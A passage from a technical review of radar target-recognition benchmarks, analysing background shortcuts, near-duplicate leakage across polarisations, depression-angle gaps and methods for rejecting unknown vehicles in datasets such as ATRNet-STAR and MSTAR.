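| Depression | 22,520 | 74,855 | 15° to 30°, 45° and 60° | 43.1% | ConvNeXt |
| Azimuth | 18,636 | 78,739 | 0–60° to 60–360° | 29.0% | ViT |
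| Band | 27,711 | 27,763 | X to Ku, without the city | 89.2% | SARATR-X |
| Polarisation | 24,361 | 73,014 | HH to HV, VH and VV | 84.6% | SARATR-X |

(The counts for the depression split come from adding up Shaya's figures for each angle. Liu and colleagues print the same two numbers for this split as for the polarisation split, which is probably a misprint.)

The scene test is hard for every network. ConvNeXt scored 96.0% on SOC-40 but 16.5% on new scenes, including 4.2% in woodland. HDANet, which also learns to outline the vehicle during training, scored 33.6% on new scenes and 27.6% in woodland. The two networks that take complex-valued images, which record the phase of the echo as well as its strength, came next with 26.1% and 29.7%, but they did worse than most of the others when the depression angle, band or polarisation changed. Liu and colleagues think phase is more sensitive to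 such changes.

Object detectors, which have to locate each vehicle as well as identify it, show a similar drop. They are scored by mean average precision, which reflects both missed vehicles and false alarms and here counts a predicted box as correct if it overlaps the true box enough. The detector that did best on new scenes scored 37.2% there, down from 90.9% on SOC-40. SARATR-X, used as a detector, fell from 95.5% to 20.4%.

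The azimuth results give some indirect evidence that the networks use the vehicles. All ten did best on views between 300 and 360 degrees. ViT, a vision transformer, scored 44.4% there but only 20.3% between 240 and 300 degrees. Views between 300 and 360 degrees are roughly mirror images of the training views, because the left side of a vehicle resembles its right side. The ground has no such symmetry, and its average texture should be about equally recognisable from any direction. Part of the advantage comes from this range bordering on the training views at 0 degrees, but every network did worse between 60 and 120 degrees, which also borders on them.

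### Four polarisations of the same view

A random split such as SOC-40 can contain near-duplicates even though the drone's viewing directions are further apart than MSTAR's. To form an X-band image with a resolution of 0.15 m, the radar has to view a vehicle across an angle of about 6 degrees. City images 5 degrees apart therefore overlap by about one degree, and images from the other scenes, which are 30 degrees apart, do not overlap.

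The closer duplicates come from polarisation. The dataset's official user guide, *ATRNet-STAR-1.0使用说明* (2025), shows that each file holds one polarisation and includes it in the file name. The four files for one view show the same vehicle on the same ground from the same direction, with the same shadow.

How often does a test image have such a sibling in the training set? Liu and colleagues describe SOC-40 only as a random sample in a ratio of 7 to 3. If they assigned every image independently, each of a test image's three siblings had a 30% chance of also landing in the test set, and the chance that at least one landed in training is

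1 − 0.3³ = 0.973

By this calculation, about 97% of the test images have a sibling in the training set. Nobody appears to have published a count from the files, although the file names would make counting easy. If Liu and colleagues had put all four polarisations of each image in the same set, the figure would be zero.

HH and VV images of a vehicle can differ considerably, because vertical and horizontal edges reflect the two polarisations differently. HV and VH images should be almost identical apart from receiver noise when the radar sends and receives from the same place. HV and VH images make up half the dataset, and if each image were assigned independently to the training or test set, 70% of those in the test set would have the matching image in training.

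Near-duplicates may therefore account for much of the 96.4% on SOC-40. The user guide lists a version of the complex-valued images that groups the four polarisations of each view, with 17,003 groups for training and 7,243 for testing. Training the same network on individual images from this split and from the ordinary one, with training sets of equal size, would show how much the other polarisations of a test view contribute to the score.

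By design, the polarisation split trains a network on the HH image of a view and tests it on the HV, VH and VV images of the same view. The band split is similar, since the X-band and Ku-band images show the same scenes from the same set of angles. Liu and colleagues conclude that ConvNeXt and SARATR-X handle changes of band and polarisation "very effectively". The networks may handle these changes in the vehicle's echoes, but the scores of 84.6% and 89.2% could also come partly from recognising the ground. There seem to be no published background-only or target-only results for either split.

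### What the background contributes

Shaya ran these controls on SOC-40 and the scene split, using the same method as on MSTAR. The mask was an 80-pixel square centred on the vehicle's bounding box. Shaya used at most 800 training chips per class on SOC-40, so the full-image score is 90.8% instead of the 96.0% ConvNeXt reached with all the data. The table shows averages over three runs of ConvNeXt-Small.

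| Input | SOC-40 | New scenes | Training scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full image | 90.8% | 22.8% | 96.8% |
| Background only | 63.3% | 6.9% | 75.6% |
| Target only | 87.3% | 30.8% | 94.7% |
| Mask position only | 5.2% | 5.2% | 6.9% |

The last column gives the accuracy of the same networks as in the "new scenes" column, measured on images that Shaya held back from the sandstone and bare-soil training set.

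With the vehicle hidden, the network still correctly classified 63.3% of the SOC-40 test images, 25 times the chance level. Collecting images in five scenes did not remove the shortcut. The variety of scenes may have done little to weaken it, because a random split puts every scene in both the training and test sets.

Some of the 63.3% could come from shadows. The guide's example vehicle, an SUV 1.88 m tall, casts a 7 m shadow at a depression angle of 15 degrees. If a pixel is about as wide as the resolution, the mask reaches 5 or 6 m from the centre of the bounding box, so the tip of the shadow may remain visible. At 30 degrees the mask should cover the 3.3 m shadow. A bus or a long truck might also extend past the mask.

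Results on new scenes suggest that these leftover traces of the vehicle, such as a shadow tip or the end of a truck, matter less than the ground. They should still be of some use when the vehicle moves to a new scene, yet background-only accuracy fell to 6.9%, barely above the 5.2% that the network scored from the position of the mask alone. The evidence is weaker because Liu and colleagues find shadows less distinct in the complex scenes, so the shadow cue could have disappeared along with the ground cue.

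Siblings may also have raised the 63.3% that the network scored on images that did not show the vehicle. Shaya trained on 28,800 images, about 30% of the whole dataset. If images were assigned independently, the chance that a test image had at least one polarisation sibling in the training set is 1 − 0.7³, or about 65%. The network could therefore sometimes have matched a particular patch of ground seen from a particular direction, which is easier than learning what all the ground around one vehicle has in common.

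In new scenes, removing the background raised accuracy from 22.8% to 30.8%. The gain was 8.6 points in the factory, 8.0 in the city and 3.9 in woodland. Liu and colleagues had suggested that background interference caused the low scores, and Shaya's experiment measured its effect. A network that only ignored the area outside the square would have come close to HDANet's 33.6%, the best published result.

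Shaya concludes that the background "misleads" the network, which could happen in two ways. The network may have learned a shortcut, associating a certain patch of sandstone with a certain truck, and applied it to new ground. Or it may have learned no shortcut and performed worse because the bright walls and trees were absent from its training images. Shaya trained a separate network for each kind of input, so the 8 points include both effects. A test could separate them by taking the network trained on full images and replacing the surroundings in its test images with sandstone from a different vehicle's location. If the network then tended to misclassify targets as that other vehicle, this would show that it had learned the shortcut.

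### Why accuracy stays low without the background

The background accounts for a small part of the failure. Accuracy dropped by 74 points on full images and by 64 points on target-only images between the training scenes and the new ones.

One reason is that buildings and trees change the image of the vehicle itself. A tall object casts a shadow behind it and produces layover in front, where its top appears closer to the radar than its base because it is nearer to the aircraft. In an image projected onto the ground, the layover of an object of height h reaches h × tan δ at a depression angle δ. For a tree 10 m tall, the two distances are:

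| Depression angle | Length of shadow | Reach of layover |
|---|---|---|
| 15° | 37 m | 3 m |
| 30° | 17 m | 6 m |
| 45° | 10 m | 10 m |
| 60° | 6 m | 17 m |

A car in a tree's shadow receives little of the radar's beam and may almost vanish from the image. If the car is between the tree and the radar, echoes from the branches can appear on top of it, an effect called layover. Shadow is the main problem at shallow angles, and layover is the main problem at steep ones. Cropping the image to an 80-pixel square fixes neither problem. Liu and colleagues left out some vehicles because they were too heavily hidden to label, and including them would make the test harder.

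The target-only images also contain a lot of ground. The median bounding box in the dataset is 45 by 45 pixels, or 32% of the square. The rest is surroundings, and the vehicle does not fill the corners of the box either. The background therefore probably still has some harmful effect on the 30.8% result.

The training set has 19,584 images but only 2,448 different views, each in two bands and four polarisations. Each of the 29 types that appear only in the sandstone scene has 48 views, 12 at each depression angle. An X-band image spans about 6 degrees, so 12 of them cover about 72 of the 360 degrees around the vehicle. MSTAR has nearly 300 views of most vehicles at a depression angle of 17 degrees alone.

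This also makes the 96.8% score on the training scenes too generous a baseline. Shaya measured it on a held-out 10% of the training images. If those were chosen at random, nearly all of them had closely related images in the other 90%. The network might have scored much lower on the same sandstone viewed from directions between the training views, so part of the 74-point drop may come from unfamiliar directions.

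Comparing the city and factory scenes gives a rough check on how much unfamiliar directions reduce accuracy. City images are 5 degrees apart in azimuth, so most fall between the training directions. Factory images are 30 degrees apart, like the training images, so they should be easier if their directions line up with those in training. Target-only accuracy was 32.5% in the factory and 30.2% in the city. This small difference suggests that unfamiliar directions are not the main problem, although the scenes also differ in other ways.

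### A network pretrained on radar images

SARATR-X scored higher than ConvNeXt on MSTAR when given only the background, although it was pretrained on radar images instead of photographs. Shaya found the same on SOC-40.

| Test | Input | SARATR-X | ConvNeXt-Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR | Full image | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| MSTAR | Background only | 79.2% | 73.3% |
| SOC-40 | Full image | 91.3% | 90.8% |
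| SOC-40 | Background only | 67.5% | 63.3% |
| New scenes | Full image | 16.8% | 22.8% |
| New scenes | Target only | 26.1% | 30.8% |
| New scenes | Background only | 6.0% | 6.9% |

The advantage held in every run on both standard tests, while the full-image scores were almost the same. The tests on new scenes give partial evidence on a separate question, how much SARATR-X uses the ground when the vehicle is visible. Removing the background raised its accuracy by 9.3 points, compared with 8.0 for ConvNeXt, a small difference given the variation between runs.

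It is hard to say whether SARATR-X or ConvNeXt copes better with a change of scene, because SARATR-X was 6 points behind in Shaya's experiment but 3 points ahead in Liu and colleagues' results. ConvNeXt's score was 22.8% in one and 16.5% in the other, so the details of training matter almost as much as removing the background. Shaya had to enlarge the chips from 128 to 224 pixels for SARATR-X and did not tune either network's settings.

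Pretraining may also complicate future comparisons. *XuanJian-DINOSAR* (2026), which describes another general-purpose network for radar images, lists the 68,091 SOC-40 training images among its datasets. SOC-40 and the scene split divide the same images differently, so pretraining on the SOC-40 training set would include about 70% of the scene split's test images, though perhaps without their labels. The network's score on "new" scenes would then be hard to interpret.

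### Gaps in depression angle

The official depression test trains at 15 degrees only, so it cannot show whether images from more angles would help. Adding angles normally adds images too, which tends to raise accuracy by itself. Shaya separated the two effects by training ConvNeXt on 230 chips per class in every experiment, divided equally among the chosen angles. Shaya trained on each of the 14 possible combinations of one, two or three of the four angles, and tested at all the angles left out.

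Average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. The results for networks trained at a single angle show how much the average hides:

| Training angle | Test at 15° | Test at 30° | Test at 45° | Test at 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | – | 54.6% | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| 30° | 58.5% | – | 71.0% | 30.0% |
| 45° | 47.4% | 71.9% | – | 41.6% |
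| 60° | 29.7% | 38.7% | 49.8% | – |

The same 15-degree gap reduces accuracy far more between 45 and 60 degrees than between 30 and 45. Shaya suggests that layover, shadows and the strongest reflections all change fastest at steep angles. Layover does, since the roof of the 1.88 m SUV shifts towards the radar by a further 0.6 m between 15 and 30 degrees, 0.8 m between 30 and 45, and 1.4 m between 45 and 60. Shadows change fastest at shallow angles, and the SUV's shadow shrinks by 3.8 m between 15 and 30 degrees but only 0.8 m between 45 and 60. At 60 degrees the radar also illuminates mostly the roof and bonnet, and may miss many of the corners between the vehicle's side and the ground that dominate the image at shallower angles.

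Training on more angles did not improve accuracy when the number of images was fixed. At a gap of 15 degrees, accuracy averaged 57.9% with one training angle, 57.5% with two and 56.3% with three. A network trained at 30 degrees scored 71.0% at 45 degrees. Adding images from 60 degrees, on the other side of the test angle, changed this to 71.3%. Adding images from 15 degrees instead lowered accuracy to 63.9%, because they replaced half of the more useful images from 30 degrees.

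More training images from the same angle may help mainly when the test angle is close to the training angle. Liu and colleagues trained a ConvNeXt at 15 degrees on about 560 images per class, while Shaya used 207 after setting some aside for validation. The ConvNeXt scored 63.2% at 30 degrees, 45.1% at 45 degrees and 21.3% at 60 degrees. Compared with the first row of the table, these scores are 9 points higher, 4 points higher and 1 point lower. The comparison is rough because the two studies trained their networks differently and used different selections of test images.

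These figures are lower than the MSTAR scores at 30 and 45 degrees, where a network had to distinguish only three vehicles. Like the MSTAR tests, the angle experiments keep the vehicles in the same scenes, and Shaya did not run background controls on them. In a related experiment, only some types lacked images at the test angle, and the network usually misclassified those vehicles as another type.

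### Other vehicle datasets

ATRNet-STAR contains no military vehicles. Four other datasets include them and vary the ground or surroundings in some way, but none offers as broad a test as ATRNet-STAR.

QinetiQ's 2004 dataset is the closest to MSTAR in subject. Liu and colleagues list it as having nine vehicle types and 4,006 airborne images, at the same 0.3 m resolution as MSTAR. The dataset's off-centre vehicles were the model for the random offsets in ATRNet-STAR. The QinetiQ data is not public, so other researchers cannot run background controls on it.

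*SAR image dataset of military ground targets with multiple poses for ATR* introduced the MGTD dataset in 2017 in response to the suspicion that MSTAR was biased. MGTD consists of 1,480 radar images of model T-64 and T-72 tanks, each 1.7 m long, on a laboratory turntable. The researchers varied the turret and gun positions and the depression angle. The radar's 5 GHz bandwidth gives a resolution of about 3 cm, equivalent to 12 cm on a tank 7 m long. According to Liu and colleagues, the training and test images have different laboratory backgrounds, which should stop a background shortcut learned in training from working in the test. But the dataset has only two types of tank, so random guessing is right half the time, and the laboratory has no grass, trees or walls to hide the target.

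In the usual test on SAMPLE, a model trains on simulated images of ten MSTAR vehicles and is tested on real images, which guards against memorising the real ground. But the vehicle's echoes, the clutter and the speckle all change together, so a low score can't be traced to any one of them.

NUAAminiSAR, from Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, shows eight military vehicles and an aircraft in a defence park, at a resolution of 0.1 m and from several depression angles. Liu and colleagues list it as closed. *Bottom-Up Scattering Information Perception Network for SAR target recognition* (2025) describes FAST-Vehicle, apparently the same collection, as a public dataset with images from March and July 2022. Training on one month and testing on the other changes the season, and so the height and moisture of any vegetation. But if the vehicles are permanent exhibits, each stood on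 the same spot in both months, next to the same paths and exhibits.

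## Rejecting vehicles outside the known classes

Even in the new scenes of ATRNet-STAR, every test image shows a vehicle type that the network was trained on. In the field, most objects, such as civilian trucks, belong to none of the trained types. A standard MSTAR network has no output for "none of these", so it has to assign each of them to one of its ten classes.

Researchers call this forced choice closed-set recognition. According to *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Open-Set Recognition* (2026), an open-set system must also handle classes absent from its training, usually by rejecting them as unknown. A vehicle from outside the known classes is called a confuser in such a test. Safaei, VS and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Open-Set Automatic Target Recognition* that, to their knowledge, theirs was the first work on open-set classification for ATR, but radar researchers had measured confuser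 rejection since at least 1997.

### Choosing a threshold

Most systems score how well each image fits the known classes and reject it if the score is below a threshold. A false acceptance occurs when the system accepts a confuser and labels it as a known class. A false rejection occurs when the system rejects a vehicle that belongs to one.

Suppose five known vehicles score 0.99, 0.97, 0.92, 0.85 and 0.60, and five confusers score 0.95, 0.80, 0.70, 0.55 and 0.40. Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other:

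| Threshold | Known vehicles accepted | Confusers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 0.90 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| 0.75 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| 0.50 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

Plotting one column against the other at every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under it, the AUROC, equals the chance that a randomly chosen known vehicle scores higher than a randomly chosen confuser. Here the known vehicle scores higher in 20 of the 25 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.80. Perfect separation gives an AUROC of 1, and random scores give about 0.5.

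The reliability of an accepted label depends on how common confusers are, but the AUROC does not. According to slides from Sandia National Laboratories, an older recogniser could not calculate its confidence correctly without the ratio of targets to confusers.

### Confuser tests on MSTAR images

Novak and colleagues ran an early confuser test with their template classifier. They gave it images of the six new vehicles of known types, which it should have accepted. They also gave it 499 images of the HMMWV (a light military vehicle) and the M35 truck, which it should have labelled "unknown" because it had no templates for them. The table shows the share of images it rejected.

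| Resolution | Six new vehicles of known types | HMMWV | M35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m | 3.6% | 76.6% | 98.4% |
| 0.5 m | 3.3% | 25.0% | 94.9% |
| 1.0 m | 5.5% | 9.0% | 68.6% |

Coarser resolution barely changed false rejections but greatly increased false acceptances. At 1 m, the classifier labelled 145 of the 244 HMMWV images as the M113, a tracked troop carrier. Both vehicles are a little under five metres long, and few other details are visible at that resolution. Sharpening the images with superresolution raised the number of rejected confuser images from 438 to 471 at 0.3 m, and from 197 to 323 at 1 m.

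The choice of confuser matters. A test at 0.5 m with only the M35 would have suggested that the classifier rejected nearly all unknown vehicles, while a test with only the HMMWV would have suggested the opposite.

The test that became common on the public MSTAR data has three target classes (BMP2, BTR70 and T72) and two confusers, the D7 bulldozer and the 2S1 howitzer. The thesis *Discriminative models for robust image classification* (2016) traces this choice to a study of correlation filters that it calls perhaps the first work on confuser rejection in SAR, though Novak and colleagues' test was probably earlier. Patnaik and Casasent (2005), in *MINACE filter classification algorithms for ATR using MSTAR data*, already called the three-class data a benchmark and tested it with two confusers. Ramamoorthy and Casasent (2004), in *Classification and rejection of MSTAR data*, extended the task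 to eight target classes and two confusers.

The thesis also proposes its own method. For each known class, it builds one model of that class and another of all the other classes together, then calculates, as a ratio, how much better the first model fits the image. If this ratio is low for every class, the system rejects the image. Judged by ROC curves, the method rejected both confuser vehicles and chips of empty ground better than four older methods.

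### Confidence and OpenMax

The easiest score to use is the network's own confidence. A network gives each known class i a raw score zᵢ, and the softmax function converts these into positive numbers that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ)

The system accepts the image if the largest pᵢ reaches the threshold. The temperature τ is normally 1, and higher values make the pᵢ more equal.

Softmax depends only on the differences between raw scores. If a network gives the T62 a score of 5 and the other nine classes 0, its confidence in "T62" is 94%. If all ten scores were 20 points lower, perhaps because the image resembled none of the classes, the confidence would still be 94%.

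Unknown objects that closely resemble a known class are especially difficult to reject. Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, study such objects in photographs and point out that an ordinary classifier accepts them with high confidence. A confidence threshold high enough to reject them would probably reject many known objects as well.

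OpenMax adds an "unknown" output to a network. For each known class, it averages the network's activations (the numbers its internal units produce for an image) over the training images that the network classified correctly, and measures each image's distance from that average. It then fits a Weibull distribution, which describes extreme values, to the largest distances. OpenMax uses the fitted distribution to estimate the probability that a new image is too far from the average to belong to the class.

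OpenMax converts this probability into a weight wᵢ, near 1 for a typical member of class i and near 0 for an outlier. It multiplies the raw scores of the leading classes by their weights and gives the amount it has removed to the new output:

z(unknown) = Σᵢ zᵢ(1 − wᵢ)

A softmax over all the scores, including the new "unknown" score, gives the final answer. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) reports that this approach greatly reduces the obvious errors networks make on unfamiliar images.

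*LIME-Assisted Automatic Target Recognition with SAR Images* (Oveis, Giusti and colleagues, 2023) used OpenMax to pick out unknown MSTAR samples and then used them to teach the network new classes. *JointHRRP-Net* (2026) applies OpenMax to range profiles, one-dimensional plots of echo strength against distance, recorded under jamming. The system accepted 99.75% of the known targets and had an AUROC of 0.905. These figures are compatible because a low threshold can accept almost every known target along with many unknown ones.

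### Distance in feature space

The last layers of a network represent each image as a list of numbers, called features, which can be treated as a point in space. Images of one class tend to form a cluster, so a system can reject any image whose point is far from every cluster.

*Incremental Learning-Based Open-Set Classification of Unknown UAVs via RF Signal Semantics* (2026), which concerns the radio signals of drones, sets a separate threshold for each class. If a class has mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, the Mahalanobis distance of a point z is

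d = √[(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)]

This distance gives more weight to deviations in directions where the class varies little. The threshold is the average distance of the class's own samples plus three standard deviations, which would accept more than 99% of those samples if their distances followed a normal distribution.

In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025) tested a nearest-neighbour version on radar images. They scaled every feature vector to length 1, measured the distance from each reference image to its nearest neighbour, and set the threshold so that about 1% of these distances would exceed it. A new image counted as an outlier if its distance to the nearest reference image exceeded the threshold.

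The networks were trained on simulated SAMPLE images with heavy random noise added to every pixel. The table gives the range across the four networks that Rainey and colleagues analysed in detail. For the accuracy figures, the networks had to choose a class for every image, including those that the distance test would reject.

| Test images | Marked as outliers | Identified correctly |
|---|---|---|
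| Simulated vehicles, without the added noise | 48–92% | 91–99% |
| Real vehicles at about 14–17° | 16–32% | 69–87% |
| Real vehicles at about 30° | 82–96% | 26–81% |
| Photographs of objects, and pure noise | 100% | – |

All the vehicles belonged to known classes. The method marked far more of the clean simulated images as outliers than of the real images at similar angles, even though the simulated images were the easiest to identify. One network marked 109 of the 114 real images at 30 degrees as outliers, although it had identified 87 of those 109 correctly.

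Rainey and colleagues conclude that outlier detection is not a good proxy for whether a network can do its task. The odd result on simulated images may have occurred because the distance reflects how grainy an image is. The clean simulated images lacked the noise of the training images, whereas the real ones had speckle. The experiment included no confuser vehicles, so the perfect rejection of photographs and noise is weak evidence that the method would reject unfamiliar tanks.

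### Training with outlier examples

Another approach shows the network examples of what it should reject. Inkawhich (2023), in *A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, first trained a feature extractor on about 100,000 unlabelled radar chips, 90% of which showed ship-like targets. Inkawhich then trained a small classifier on those features with seven randomly chosen MSTAR classes and at most 25 chips per class, using the 100,000 chips again as outliers. The training minimised

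(error on known vehicles) + 0.5 × (error on outliers)

where the error on an outlier is lowest when the network gives all seven classes the same probability. At test time, the system used a softmax threshold with a temperature of 100. The table compares the AUROC with and without outlier training at 25 chips per class, averaged over 250 runs.

| Unknown images | Without outliers | With outliers |
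|---|---|---|
| The other three MSTAR classes | 0.817 | 0.840 |
| Simulated vehicles on road | 0.683 | 0.973 |
| Simulated vehicles on "medium" background | 0.612 | 0.936 |
| Simulated vehicles on grass | 0.525 | 0.872 |
| Random noise | 0.213 | 0.995 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.222 | 0.958 |

Without outlier training, the network was usually more confident about random noise than about real vehicles of known types. Outlier training fixed this, but it improved the AUROC on unfamiliar MSTAR vehicles by only 0.023.

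Inkawhich also found that rejecting unknown vehicles conflicted with tolerating new angles. Known vehicles seen at 30 degrees, after training at 17, scored about as low as unknown vehicles. A threshold that rejected most of the unknown vehicles would also have rejected most of the known ones at 30 degrees.

In *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection*, Flynn, Ebersole and Zelnio (2025) used actual vehicles as outliers. They trained networks to recognize ten target classes and reject three other classes, called confusers. They then tested the networks on real images of the targets, those three confusers and confusers absent from training.

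The score was the length of the feature vector (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). During training, a penalty pushed this length towards zero for confusers and above 50 for targets. The networks were trained on simulated images, either alone or with 250 real ones.

| Networks combined | Real training images | AUROC | Accuracy on targets, forced choice | Accuracy with rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
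| 1 | 0 | 0.823 | 43.2% | 41.2% |
| 1 | 250 | 0.912 | 86.2% | 71.0% |
| 25 | 0 | 0.797 | 35.2% | 31.6% |
| 25 | 250 | 0.952 | 92.2% | 74.0% |

Averaging 25 networks helped only when they had trained on some real images. Even then, accuracy fell from 92% to 74% once the test included confusers and a threshold, largely because the system assigned many confusers to two target classes. A small extra network that learned to combine the 25 outputs raised accuracy on this test to 76.3%. A system with an AUROC of 0.95 can therefore still be wrong about a quarter of the time at the threshold its designers chose.

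### Rejecting the ground instead of the vehicle

If a confuser stands on different ground from the targets, a system can reject it without recognising anything unusual about the vehicle. This can happen in the common MSTAR confuser test, where images of the three target classes normally come from Alabama but those of one confuser, the 2S1, come from Florida. Images of the other confuser, the D7, probably do too, since neither vehicle is among the eighteen in Novak and colleagues' image of the Alabama site. If so, a classifier could get a perfect score by rejecting every vehicle on Florida grass.

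The reverse arrangement has the same weakness. *Electromagnetic Scattering Kernel Guided Reciprocal Point Learning for SAR Open-Set Recognition* (2024) follows earlier work in treating the BMP2, BTR70 and T72 as unknown and training on the other seven MSTAR classes. Apparently only the BTR60 images among those seven come from Alabama. The study found that methods with better closed-set performance also tended to do better on the open-set test, and attributed this to better feature extraction. Methods that were better at recognising the ground could produce the same correlation.

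Inkawhich's results give some evidence that the background affects rejection. The simulated vehicles were harder to reject on grass, where the MSTAR vehicles stood, than on road. The chance that one would outscore a known vehicle was 12.8% on grass and 2.7% on road. A background shortcut would produce a difference in this direction, but Inkawhich did not design this as a background control, and changing the surface also changes the contrast around the vehicle.

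Training on outlier examples may create a similar shortcut. Most of Inkawhich's outliers were ships, and they came from other sensors, so the network could learn to assign low confidence to any image that did not look like MSTAR. This would explain why outlier training helped so much with simulated vehicles and so little with unfamiliar vehicles from MSTAR. Another possible explanation is that the unfamiliar MSTAR vehicles looked more like the known ones.

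If confusers share the background of the known classes, the shortcut causes false acceptances instead. A network that associates a patch of grass with the T62 may accept any truck parked there as a T62.

Novak and colleagues' test avoids the site problem because the confusers and the new target vehicles stood in one array in Alabama. The classifier also had no templates from any of the test vehicles, so memorised patches of ground could not have separated the two groups. However, their classifier was not a neural network, and none of the neural-network studies described here measured rejection with the vehicles masked. Oveis and colleagues used a heatmap-based measure to study background correlations in recognition results, but did not use it as a control on rejection.

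The public MSTAR data would allow a better test. A network could train on the usual three target classes from Alabama, then face four groups:

| | Alabama | Florida |
|---|---|---|
| Known type | BMP2, BTR70 and T72 | The eight extra T72s |
| Confuser | BTR60 | 2S1 and D7 |

A system that relied on the site would accept the BTR60 and reject the Florida T72s, while one that relied on the vehicle would do the opposite. The groups are imperfectly matched because the BTR60 closely resembles the BTR70 and some of the extra T72s carry different equipment. Masking the vehicles in all four groups and measuring the AUROC again would show how much the ground alone could contribute.

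*Wide angle SAR data for target discrimination research* describes another option, a 2008 radar collection with repeated makes and models of vehicles in three parking lots. It also includes seven confusers that the radar imaged on some of its orbits. Because the confusers belong to the same collection, a system could not reject them by recognising a different sensor.

### When the library has gaps

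Incomplete training images can also cause a network to mistake one known vehicle for another. Shaya simulated this with a ConvNeXt network and the 40 vehicle types of ATRNet-STAR. Thirty types had 115 training images at each of two depression angles, one of which was the test angle. The other ten had the same total of 230 images, all at the angle not used for testing. Shaya ran the experiment with four different groups of ten, so that every type lacked test-angle images once. Shaya then compared the results with those of networks trained on no images at the test angle.

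| Training angle of the ten types | Test angle | Accuracy when all 40 types lack the test angle | Accuracy on the ten when only they lack it | Accuracy on the other thirty | Images of the ten labelled as one of the thirty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 45° | 71.0% | 68.6% | 85.6% | 26.4% |
| 15° | 45° | 41.0% | 28.7% | 81.1% | 68.7% |
| 15° | 60° | 22.4% | 9.0% | 68.6% | 89.5% |

Adding images of thirty types at the test angle made the network worse at recognising the other ten. With a gap of 45 degrees, accuracy on those ten fell from 22.4% to 9.0%, and in one run to 2.7%. The network misclassified 89.5% of their images as belonging to the thirty types, compared with 75% expected from uniform guessing among all 40.

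Both percentages are shares of all images of the ten types. The network was wrong on 91.0% of these images, so in about 98% of its errors it chose one of the thirty types. Guessing uniformly among the 39 wrong answers would have led it to choose one of the thirty in 77% of errors.

Shaya suggests that the network used the appearance of the test angle as a cue to the class. Every training image at 60 degrees showed one of the thirty types, so ruling out the other ten at that angle reduced the training error. The short shadows and strong layover at 60 degrees then became a shortcut that failed on the ten missing types.

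This result comes from a closed-set test. The network had trained on 230 images of each of the ten vehicle types, so the correct label was always available. The error resembles an open-set error because the system labels a vehicle it cannot recognise as a type it recognises more reliably. An open-set system that returned "unknown" would avoid naming the wrong vehicle, but it would still fail to identify a type it had been trained on.

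Shaya describes the wrong answers as "confident" but did not measure confidence or include an option to reject, so a threshold might catch some of the errors. Inkawhich's low scores for known vehicles at 30 degrees give some reason to think so, but in that experiment none of the classes had training images at the test angle. In Shaya's experiment, the network had seen many vehicles at the test angle and might be more confident in naming one of them.

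Shaya proposes using the depression angle directly, since the operator knows it. For each candidate class, the system would calculate the gap between the image's angle and the nearest angle in that class's training images, and pass the image to an analyst if the gap was large. Checking only the class that the network chose would miss most of these errors, because the thirty types have training images at the test angle. Checking all 40 would send every image at that angle to an analyst, so the rule needs a reliable way to narrow the candidates first.

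## Removing or replacing the background in training

Imaging every vehicle type on many kinds of ground would break the link between ground and label, but few researchers can afford such a collection. Most have tried to weaken the link by removing the background, pasting the vehicle onto other ground, or adding a term to the training loss that discourages the network from using the ground.

The ordinary MSTAR test cannot show whether removing or replacing the background in training works, because the ground predicts the label in both the training and test images. A network that stops using the ground may even lose accuracy on this test. Showing a benefit requires test images with different ground. Most studies make these by pasting MSTAR vehicles onto other MSTAR ground, and only a few results come from vehicles that a radar imaged at a new location.

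### Cutting out the vehicle

Heiligers and Huizing scored 97.2% on segmented MSTAR targets, only 0.4 points below their score on full chips. They found the targets' outlines by projecting 3D models of the vehicles into the images, as SARbake does. This method requires the vehicle's type and orientation in advance. Peng, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment*, point out that a user is unlikely to have such an outline before identifying the target.

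As in the background-only test, the outline's shape can reveal the target's class. Training a network on masks with every pixel inside them set to the same value would show how much of the 97.2% could come from the outline's shape.

Peng and colleagues tested ResNet-18 with ideal and automatic outlines of the vehicles. With the ideal outlines, from SARbake, it scored 97.3%, and changing the ground made no difference because the masks removed it. With outlines computed from the image alone, it scored 95.2% on ordinary chips but lost 40.9 points when the vehicles appeared against different clutter.

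Many such programs use a constant false alarm rate (CFAR) detector, which marks a pixel as part of the vehicle if it is much brighter than the clutter. An illustrative calculation shows why a change of ground upsets it. In a single-look image, the chance that a clutter pixel with mean power μ exceeds a threshold T is exp(−T/μ). To keep this chance at one in a thousand, the detector sets

T = μ ln 1000 ≈ 6.9μ

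A chip of 128 by 128 pixels then has about 16 false detections. Suppose the vehicle moves to grass that reflects twice as much power, a change of 3 dB. If the detector doubles its threshold to match, it loses every part of the vehicle whose brightness falls between the old and new thresholds. If it keeps the old threshold, it falsely detects about 3% of the clutter pixels, or about 500, nearly as many as a tank's hull covers. In both cases the classifier receives shapes unlike those it trained on.

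Removing the background can reduce accuracy much more on real images than on simulated ones. In *IRASNet*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained a ResNet on the simulated vehicle images in SAMPLE. It scored 93.8% on full real images, but 70.1% when they trained and tested it on only the vehicle and its shadow. On simulated test images, the same segmentation lowered accuracy by less than 0.1 points.

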